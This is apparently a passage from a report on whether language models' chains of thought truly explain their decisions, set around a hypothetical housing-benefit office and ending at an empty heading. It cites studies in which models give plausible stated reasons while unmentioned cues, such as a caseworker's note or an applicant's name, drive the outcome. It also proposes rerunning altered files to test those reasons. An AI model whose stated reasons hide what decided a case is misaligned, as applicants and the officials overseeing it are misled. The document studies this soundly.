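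In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a model can give different reasons for the same job application, and that these reasons can affect its decision. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B the same CVs under different names and picked eight prompts on which its decisions varied. For each CV and name, they generated 500 chains of thought and restarted the model once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of an interview changed after one appeared. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, for example, appeared in only some runs, but they reduced the chance of an interview in those runs. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

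So text that varies between runs can still affect the decision. It can also leave out something that influenced the decision, as the chains did when they were steered by a cue they never mentioned. In the same experiment, the candidate's name changed how often the model wrote helpful or damaging sentences. On average, those differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men in the model's decisions, though this estimate comes from a regression that was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

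Getting the same outcome on different grounds each time is more suspicious than getting an outcome that changes along with its grounds. In the housing case, the applicant may fail several conditions, and the model may refuse her on whichever one it checks first. Or the caseworker's note may push the model towards refusal, and it may produce a different justification each time. If the officer finds that the file supports only the income ground, the second explanation becomes more likely, although the model may also just be misreading the file.

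Instability clearly undermines the idea that the text states a rule that the office applies to everyone. If the model had reliably applied the rule "income above the limit", it would not have granted the benefit to the same applicant in 3 runs out of 20. The stated reason may be true of one run and still be a poor guide to how the office treats the next person with the same income. Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, as the large disparities in US asylum decisions reviewed in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) suggest, but one person does not usually decide the same case differently within an afternoon.

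*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model cannot guarantee stable reasoning across similar cases, so in benefit decisions it should only extract facts from the file. A separate probabilistic model of the statutory conditions would then determine eligibility. The same rule would apply to everyone, though the extracted facts could still vary from run to run.

### Would a fixed seed or a majority vote help?

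A random seed is a number that determines the software's random choices. With the same seed, the same file should in principle produce the same text, which helps an auditor reproduce a decision. Fixing the seed does not make the decision less arbitrary. If one seed produces a refusal based on income and another a refusal based on residence, fixing the first only means that nobody sees the second. It also does not ensure equal treatment, because the next applicant's file contains different words and the same random choices can lead to a different result.

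Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing a model to give a single output hides its uncertainty and its rare failures. They would rather reproduce the spread of outputs than any single output. This is a good argument about testing a model, but their slogan "deterministic inference kills" goes too far for an agency, which has good reasons to want to reproduce a particular decision.

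Many offices could not make a model give the same output every time. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and system configuration are the same. According to OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

An agency could instead run the file several times. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that agencies consider this, because variation can reveal uncertainty and agreement gives more confidence. He is right that variation can reveal uncertainty. An office could go further and adopt the majority outcome, which would remove most of the chance from clear cases. If the model refuses an applicant 85% of the time, the majority outcome of 21 runs will almost always be refusal. If it refuses her 55% of the time, the majority outcome will be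 refusal only about two times in three, so chance would still play a large part in the closest cases.

A majority vote across runs also does not supply a reason for the decision. Of the 20 runs, 17 refused the housing applicant, but no single ground appeared in more than 9 of those. If the office attaches one of the explanations that cite income, it presents one run's reasoning as the reasoning behind all 17 refusals. The office would do better to treat the split as a sign that an officer should decide the case herself.

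Agreement between runs deserves less confidence than Ascher gives it, because runs of the same model share its mistakes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from statistical results. They gave nearly identical answers every time, but some of those answers had no genes in common with the correct list. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models could tell which regulatory conditions a machine can check and which need judgment. GPT-4o seemed stable when the wording changed, but mainly because it nearly always answered "judgment".

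Using several models may not solve this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the models adopted the same one or came close to it. An agency that relied on the models' agreement would probably not have noticed that the question was open.

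## Why do readers believe the text?

An officer who reads one recommendation doesn't have the altered files or repeated runs that researchers use, so she has to judge from the wording alone whether the text shows how the model reached its result. People do badly at this, partly because they rely on cues that work reasonably well with human writers.

### Picking out the steps that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence, left the rest unchanged, and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence at temperature zero. If the target's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

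Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a chain of thought up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. Scientific training, familiarity with reasoning texts and extra time made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that shared choice was right only 40% of the time.

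In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the sprint length changed nothing, even though that sentence looks like the source, presumably because the model still had the problem in its context window. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started working out something else.

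This example suggests that the 29% score somewhat understates readers' ability. The test measures influence on one later sentence, and a filler phrase can change what the model writes next without changing its answer. Most readers were probably looking for the sentence with the information. Scores also varied greatly by model, from 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 20.9% for Qwen, which is below chance. But an officer could easily make the same mistake with the housing file. She sees the yearly income in step four and "income above the limit" in step five, and assumes that the model took the figure from step four, when it may have used the payslips instead.

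*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures influence on the final answer instead, though its readers were language models. It defines the importance of a step as

importance = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

and estimates both probabilities from reruns. A step counted as consequential if it almost certainly moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main set of maths solutions, which a small Qwen model had written, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Four Qwen models then read the solutions and rated every step. The best of them did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the highest that the noise in the measurements allowed.

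Training the readers on measured examples helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained readers rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in correct ones. A wrong solution often has a conspicuous error, such as a final answer that no earlier step supports. A correct solution has no such error, and neither does a housing refusal in which every step is true. People might do better than these models, but the results from Levy and colleagues give little reason to expect it.

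In some chains, no step matters. The same researchers gave a model 100 accounts of people's own behaviour, chosen because other people strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the model was given a cue that the writer was not in the wrong. In most of the cued chains, a reader who picked any step as decisive would have been mistaken by this measure, even if the step mentioned the cue.

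### Why it reads like a record

Readers have a sensible reason to treat first-person reasoning as a report, because when a person writes it, it usually is one, at least in part. A caseworker who writes "I added up the payslips and compared the total with the limit" has probably done so. She can remember doing it, inventing it would take some effort, and she could get into trouble for lying. So she is more likely to write that sentence if income decided the case than if something else did, which makes the sentence evidence that income decided it.

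An official might cite income in 90% of the refusals that income decided and in 30% of those that something else decided. If a reader initially thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the official's sentence raises the probability that income decided the case from 50% to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If a model cites income in 90% of refusals whatever decided them, its sentence leaves the probability at 50%. The two sentences can be identical, so the reader cannot tell from the text which one is evidence that income decided the case.

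Chains of thought also contain many phrases that sound like a person thinking, such as "okay, let's see" and "hmm". Levy and colleagues suggest that readers interpret this text by the conventions of ordinary human writing, and so construct a convincing story about how one part led to another.

### More trust, but not better judgment

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives the share of responses that rated the text helpful for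 understanding how the AI reached its answer.

| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers, but the raw chain left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little.

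The helpfulness ratings are more worrying, because participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after the answer existed. They gave the lowest rating to the raw chain, the only text in the experiment that could have influenced the answer. An agency that asked its staff which of these texts best explained the decision would probably choose the wrong one.

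A larger experiment gives better evidence that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people descriptions of individuals and GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

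Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overdone. GPT-4o made each prediction before explaining it, so these results apply most directly to explanations written after the answer.

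In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants estimated the probability that an answer was right after seeing it with a long explanation (typically about 60 to 115 words), a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The probability that someone rated a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, where guessing would give 0.5.

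The models in that experiment are old, and a modern chain of thought can be a hundred times longer than the experiment's longest explanations, so confidence may not keep rising with length. The experiment also found a remedy, which was to open explanations with "I am not sure" when the model gave its own answer a low probability. People's confidence then tracked accuracy better.

An officer may not notice when a text leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral judgment each, about a picture and a short description, together with a model's chain of reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains that contained a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the 39% were probably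 lucky guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who agreed reported fewer errors. The correlation doesn't establish which came first, since noticing an error may also make someone disagree. But an agency still has reason to worry about an officer who already expects to refuse the applicant. The missing steps in this experiment also left a gap in the argument, which made them easier to find than the caseworker's note would be.

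### Officials and automated advice

Most of these participants were members of the public with only a small payment at stake. Officials have more training and responsibility, but also more files to get through. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. The Nevada plan, with five minutes for each ruling on unemployment benefits, would combine a complex task with severe time pressure. In extreme cases, officials have approved machine-written rationales without reviewing them.

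People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject an algorithm's advice when they should have followed it. Officials also do not always defer to a machine more than to a person. Three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

One of those experiments did find selective adherence. Its 904 participants, all ordinary citizens, followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they may have been more careful than usual because they took part shortly after a scandal in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural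 research in public administration, still lists both automation bias and selective adherence among the risks of giving civil servants AI tools.

For a housing office, deferring to the model selectively could be worse than deferring every time. Suppose an officer accepts the model's five tidy steps about an applicant she already distrusts, but carefully checks the same five steps for an applicant she likes. Her prejudice then affects who gets the benefit, but both files contain only the model's neutral reasons.

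### Is the text an explanation at all?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model asked to explain an answer does not inspect its parameters or the calculation behind that answer, so its explanation is no more a report of that calculation than any other output is. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. In one of his examples, ChatGPT cited a court case that did not exist. When New York lawyers asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT assured them that legal databases contained it.

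This is a good argument against trusting such answers, but Sarkar is too quick to assume that the model has no access to the earlier calculation. When a model explains an answer within the same conversation, it can draw on intermediate results from the earlier tokens. Whether it does so accurately has to be tested, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a reason for doubt. The argument also applies less well to a chain of thought, because a chain of thought can help produce the answer.

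Barez and colleagues argue that a model performs many calculations in parallel, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences and can describe only one of them. The parallel calculations can also be redundant, so blocking one has little effect on the answer.

Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain of thought need not describe every calculation, and their conclusion is more moderate than Sarkar's title. They say that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further tests, but that people should keep using it to communicate with models and monitor them.

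Other researchers think that a text can be valuable even if it misdescribes where the answer came from. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification against the patient's symptoms, but Barez and colleagues worry that doctors will trust the model too much and that the textbook reasons will hide systematic errors in how it actually makes diagnoses. Sarkar also accepts that such text can help people evaluate an answer. For instance, someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the model's internal calculations wouldn't help her much.

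### Is the income figure right, and is that why?

Suppose the income limit in the housing case is 25,000 and step four gives the applicant's yearly income as 25,800, from twelve payslips of 2,150. The officer can add up the payslips and look up the limit. If she finds that the applicant worked for only eleven months and the model counted one payslip twice, the income is 23,650 and the refusal is wrong. The text helped because it gave her a figure to check, and it would have helped just as much if another model had written it or if the recommendation had come from a coin toss.

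Now suppose that 25,800 is correct. The officer knows that the rules support a refusal, and she can refuse the benefit herself on that ground. But she has learned nothing about whether the model would have recommended refusal without the note "refused last year", because the payslips add up to the same total either way.

If the rules require a refusal, confusing these two questions may do this applicant little harm. But the officer may conclude from a correct figure that the model decides cases on income. If the model is actually responding to the note, it may also recommend refusing people whose income is below the limit, and give another legitimate-sounding reason.

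The confusion matters more when the rules leave the officer a choice. Suppose she may waive the income limit for families in hardship. An accurate description of the income, the rent and the child could support either decision, just as identical finances supported both an approval and a rejection in the experiment on loan applicants' religion. She could confirm every fact in the text and still not know why the recommendation went against the family.

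Even facts can be hard to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with help from machine-written explanations, retrieved evidence or both. Their confidence averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should respond that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. A housing office could try this by having its model write the cases for granting and refusing the benefit. That might help the officer decide better, but it would not show her what led the model to its recommendation.

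## Are human officials' reasons more reliable?

People also misreport why they act, and psychologists have good evidence, some of it from judges, that even sincere explanations can be wrong. Courts accept officials' reasons anyway. If a housing officer's account of her decision is no more accurate than a model's, it may be unfair to distrust only the model's. Anyone who wants faithful explanations from machines has to answer this objection.

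### Stockings, detergent and faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic experiments. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked.

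In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, the word pairs raised the share of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the pairs as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these admissions did not match the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson found that, across the eight target words, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the estimated number who had been influenced.

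People also credited things that had no effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and omitting it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, with general theories about what usually causes what, and so are right when the real cause is the obvious one. Claude's account of carrying the 1 may have a similar origin.

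Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for a sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from access to one's reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated it in their choice-blindness experiments, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. The experiments show that people can give a reason they never had, but not that they are usually wrong about their reasons for choices they did make.

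Later critics accepted that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons but rejected the claim that people have no access to those reasons. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related experiment found clear evidence that people did have access. Other psychologists defended verbal reports as data, especially when people think aloud during a task instead of explaining themselves afterwards.

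Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that reports are sometimes correct. So the experiments don't give an error rate for officials, but they do weaken the inference that a sincere official is accurate. If an official often doesn't notice what swayed her, she might cite income in 80% of the refusals she made for other reasons, instead of the 30% assumed earlier. Her explanation would then raise the probability that income was the reason from 50% to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)), instead of 75%.

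### Judges and an unlikeable defendant

Judges have more training than shoppers, more time, and a professional duty to ignore irrelevant facts. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether judges do ignore them. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, closely based on a real case. A lower chamber had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. Both sides agreed that he knew of the crimes and had not aimed his help at them specifically. The only question was whether the law required such specific aim for a conviction.

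Each judge saw one of two defendants. One was a Serb who had said that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The other was a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation. Neither man's character was relevant to the legal question. The experiment also varied whether an earlier decision by the same court favoured the defence or the prosecution, though neither version was conclusive.

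The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but the defendant's identity had a large one. The judges upheld the Croat's conviction in 7 of 17 cases and the Serb's at a rate 45 percentage points higher. The study's *Online Appendix* marks three of the reversals as likely entry errors because the judges' reasons support upholding the conviction. Correcting them would still leave a gap of about 40 points.

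The judges' written reasons dealt with precedent, policy and the wording of the statute. One judge mentioned the Croat's remorse in passing and upheld his conviction. Another reversed it because the earlier decision "directs that the answer be yes". A judge in the Serb's case wrote that the defence had taken the same decision's language out of context. Both readings are reasonable, and other judges adopted the second one against the Croat. Nobody could tell from a single opinion whether the defendant's character had influenced it.

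Experiments with Chinese judges came to similar conclusions. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that irrelevant facts could sway the judges and showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. But the influences that judges leave out are not always biases. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that earlier cases influenced Chinese judges even though the judges rarely mentioned them, in a system that forbids judges to cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment.

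The effect of sympathy is much less certain than the first experiment suggests. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries and found a gap of only 9 percentage points between the two defendants (p = 0.06). Most of the original American judges were among the 299, so the gap elsewhere was probably smaller. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered. Such facts probably sway judges in some cases and not in others, and judges' opinions are a poor guide to which cases those are. Spamann and colleagues call judicial opinions "at least problematic" as evidence of how judges think.

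### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans apply a double standard. A similar argument can be made about stated reasons.

1. People are often wrong about what determined their decisions, and make up reasons afterwards.
2. Society nevertheless accepts explanations in terms of a person's beliefs and aims as good enough.
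3. A machine's stated reasons need be no worse a guide to its behaviour than a person's are to hers.
4. So it is unfair to require a fuller or more accurate account from the machine.

The evidence supports the claim that people are often wrong about their own reasons, but not that they always are. Zerilli and colleagues move rather quickly from this claim to denying that human decisions are any more transparent than a machine's. People could misreport their reasons for some decisions and still report others more accurately than a machine would.

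It is less clear that society accepts human reasons as good enough. Courts presume that officials' reasons are genuine and usually refuse to question officials about their thinking, but they don't rely on those reasons alone. Applicants can also get hearings and appeals, and an official who lies can lose her job. The presumption is one part of a system built around people, and it may work badly without the other parts.

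Nobody seems to have directly compared whether people's stated reasons are a better guide to their actual reasons than a model's are. The existing experiments do not clearly favour people. None of the people who chose stockings mentioned position, whereas reasoning models mentioned the cue that had changed their answer in between a quarter and nine-tenths of cases, depending on the model and the experiment. But those cues were often conspicuous, and models were much worse at disclosing the influence of religion on their decisions about loan applications. A fair comparison would give officials and models the same files with the same irrelevant facts.

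People and machines might need to meet different standards even if they were equally opaque. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. The reach of a model's bias is a good reason to agree. If one housing officer is biased against applicants who were refused before, the bias affects her files and her colleagues may not share it, whereas the same bias in the office's only model affects every file. A mistaken explanation of the model's decisions can therefore do more harm, and the work of checking for the mistake is spread over many more applicants.

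### Living up to a stated reason

Some philosophers argue that the comparison overlooks how giving a reason affects a person's later behaviour. She commits herself to acting on that reason in future, and other people will criticise her if she doesn't. The philosophers call this mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but tells him he lacks experience. If she hires somebody with no experience the next day, her colleagues will want to know why. She therefore has an incentive to start checking experience, and a lack of it may become her actual reason for rejecting later applicants.

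Follow-up experiments on choice blindness support this. When participants chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, people rated a political statement, and researchers falsely told some of them they had endorsed the opposite view. Many accepted that view as their own and gave reasons for it. The change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

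Giving reasons can also affect the decision at hand. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges information that made them dislike a defendant. The information had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, which summarises a series of experiments, reports that judges who had to justify their decisions in writing followed legal norms more closely and relied less on their own sense of fairness.

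This is the best argument for trusting human reasons more, but it has limits. It doesn't help the rejected applicant if the recruiter starts to care about experience only after rejecting him. Mindshaping also depends on somebody noticing when a person contradicts her stated reason. Its defenders point out that people are fairly rarely criticized for such contradictions, and infer that people mostly act on their stated reasons. That inference is weak in a benefits office, because each applicant sees only her own letter. An official with enough legal skill can also treat two people differently without contradicting herself, as Liu and Li suggest judges do.

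### Can a model be held to its reasons?

The philosophers who make this argument had in mind a machine in which one program decides and a separate program explains the decision. The explaining program cannot change how the deciding program works, so the reasons it gives do not commit the deciding program to anything. A language model that writes a chain of thought is different because it writes both the reasons and the recommendation, and the reasons are in its context window when it writes what follows.

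Something like mindshaping could therefore happen within one conversation. If the housing model writes that it is refusing to waive the income limit because the applicant's rent is under half her income, and the officer then asks about a family whose rent is 60% of theirs, the earlier statement will probably affect the model's answer. But offices normally process each file in a new context, which contains nothing the model wrote about the previous applicant unless someone adds it.

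The office could add its earlier decisions and reasons to the prompt. Each recommendation would then depend on those reasons as well as the new file and the new chain of thought. This should make the model more consistent, though how much would have to be tested. The caseworker's note could still tip a recommendation, and the model could then argue that the earlier cases were different, as a skilled lawyer would. The model also faces no embarrassment if someone catches it in a contradiction. A developer could train a model to act consistently with its stated reasons, but training would then be replacing the social pressure that helps keep people consistent.

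An agency can bind itself more firmly to a stated reason. Suppose the office adopts the ground about rent as its policy, checks every later recommendation against it, and sends any that conflict to an officer. The office now holds its decisions to that reason, whatever first led the model to write it. This is an improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to know what happens inside the model. But adopting the policy doesn't make the first letter true, and the constraint comes from the agency rather than the model. The check also catches only open conflicts with the policy. If the policy leaves some cases to judgment, the note could decide all of them without ever producing a contradiction.

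An office could also lose the benefit of having officials write their own reasons if it uses a model to write them. When Liu had judges delegate the writing, much as judges often leave the drafting of opinions to their clerks, their biases became stronger. An officer who decides first and then asks a model for a justification is in a similar position, because she does not have to test her own reasons and the model will probably supply others that stand up.

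### People are harder to test

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that "Human minds are true black boxes", whereas a model is software that people can examine. When a claims examiner denies a disability benefit, nobody can check that her stated reasons match the thinking that led to the denial, and she may not know herself. Agencies therefore make officials document their reasoning, but this holds them to account only for what they say they did. Experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review whatever their reasoning was.

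Caputo slightly overstates the psychology. Citing Nisbett and Wilson, he calls after-the-fact rationalisation the norm, but experiments with stockings and detergents can't establish that for claims examiners. His hope for models also rests partly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. He imagines a reviewer detecting a pattern of activity associated with pretext, but accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models. He also thinks after-the-fact rationalisation may be a worse problem for AI than for people.

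The argument is stronger if it relies on the simpler point that an agency can run a model again on an altered file. Spamann and Klöhn could not do this with their judges. Once a judge has decided the Serb's appeal, she cannot forget it and decide the Croat's afresh. They had to compare one group of judges with another, so they could show that the defendant's character affected the group but not which judges it affected. A judge who upheld the Serb's conviction might well have upheld the Croat's too. Somebody could run one file through a model many times with each defendant and learn how much the defendant's character mattered in that case.

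Courts tolerate unreliable reasons from human officials partly because they have no good way to test them. Questioning an official for a day might produce only a longer confabulation. There is a good way to test a model's reasons if the agency has kept the file and has access to the same model, which largely answers the objection that the law already accepts unreliable human reasons. An agency that has neither the file nor the model is about as badly placed as one that relies on an official's word.

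Caputo adds that correcting a model can do more good than correcting an official. If a court finds that one of thousands of examiners is biased, its ruling may change only the case before it, while a correction to a model reaches every case the model handles. A faulty update would spread just as widely.

### What a human official still offers

An official's reasons may be no more accurate than a model's, but she offers several things that a model does not:

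- She can testify. In the rare cases where a court allows it, a lawyer can question her under oath, compare her answers with her emails, and ask what she would have done if the income had been lower.
- She may remember the case, including things that never reached the file, such as a telephone call from the applicant or a remark by her manager.
- She has something to lose. A court can punish her for lying under oath, her employer can dismiss her, and her colleagues can stop trusting her. An agency can withdraw a model, but the prospect gives the model no reason to be careful in the way that the prospect of dismissal gives her one.
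- She can find that she is unable to justify what she was about to do, and change her mind before anyone else sees the decision. A chain of thought can also reverse course, but much of the text may come after the answer has settled.
- She holds an office, so when she gives a reason, a person with legal authority takes responsibility for it.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) list four purposes of giving legal reasons: better and fairer decisions, due process, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision maker. They think most of the value of giving reasons comes from restraining a human decision maker who cares about her reputation and expects others to review her work. They argue that machine-written explanations serve only the last purpose, greater authority, well. That is worrying because an explanation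 can make a decision more acceptable without improving it.

They go too far on due process. If the applicant learns from an accurate explanation that the note decided her case, she can challenge the note, whoever or whatever wrote the explanation. But they are right that a machine-written text does not restrain anybody merely by existing.

None of these advantages gives the official better access to her own mind. Fear of punishment discourages lies but does not prevent sincere mistakes, and her memory of the case may already include reasons she came up with afterwards. Her testimony is most useful for facts that others can check, such as whether she opened the payslips, how long she spent on the file and whether her manager called.

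She can offer these things only if she took part in the decision. If she just read the model's five steps for a minute and signed them, she never weighed the income against the note and can't remember doing so. A lawyer who asked her under oath why the office refused the applicant would learn only that she had read the text and seen nothing wrong with it.

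## Can a stated reason be tested against what the model does?

A stated reason implies answers to questions the model hasn't been asked yet. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes because "all aquatic animals swim". The user would then expect it to say yes for starfish too. If the model says no, its explanation was a poor guide to how it answers such questions, even though dolphins do swim.

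The housing office can test its model's stated reason in the same way. If income above the limit decided the case, the model should grant the benefit when the income is below the limit and the rest of the file is the same. If age was irrelevant, changing the applicant's age should not affect the decision. The office can then count how often the stated reason predicted the result.

### Six reruns of the housing file

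The income limit is 25,000, and the applicant's twelve payslips of 2,150 add up to 25,800. Suppose the office runs the original file 20 times and gets 19 refusals, each with income as the stated reason. It then changes one thing at a time and runs each version 20 times, because a single result could change by chance.

| Change to the file | Result the stated reason predicts | Refusals in 20 runs | Usual result as predicted? |
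|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips of 2,050 (income 24,600) | Grant | 1 | Yes |
| Payslips of 2,200 (income 26,400) | Refuse | 20 | Yes |
| Age 61 instead of 34 | Refuse | 18 | Yes |
| A different surname | Refuse | 19 | Yes |
| Payslips before the tenancy agreement | Refuse | 19 | Yes |
| Note "refused last year" deleted | Refuse | 4 | No |

The stated reason predicted the usual result for five of the six versions. The one failure matters more than the successes because the model's text presented income above the limit as enough for a refusal, yet without the note the model usually granted the benefit to a household that was still above the limit. Lowering the income also reversed the result, so income did make a difference, but the model usually refused only when the file contained both the high income and the note.

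The score also depends on which changes the office tries. If it tried ten more surnames and none made a difference, the score would rise to 15 out of 16, or 94%, even though the note mattered as much as before. The office should therefore report each failure as well as the score.

A reason can be too vague to test. "The application does not meet the scheme's requirements" doesn't let anyone predict the outcome for any of the six versions, so no outcome can contradict it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore measures both whether the predictions people draw from an explanation are right and how wide a range of cases the explanation lets them predict.

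Pres and colleagues give a formal version of the test. A model receives a prompt p, writes a chain of thought c and gives an answer a. The tester changes the factors that c presents as decisive, which makes a new prompt p′, and gets a new answer a′. The score is

φ = 1[c explains the difference between the two cases] − 1

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A consistent chain scores 0 and an inconsistent one scores −1.

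A tester who followed this recipe literally would give the housing model a perfect score. The model's chain of thought presents only income as decisive, so the tester would change only the income, and the model's answers to both of those versions were as predicted. To detect the note's effect, the tester must also change things the chain of thought does not mention and check that the answer stays the same.

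### Which changes should the office try?

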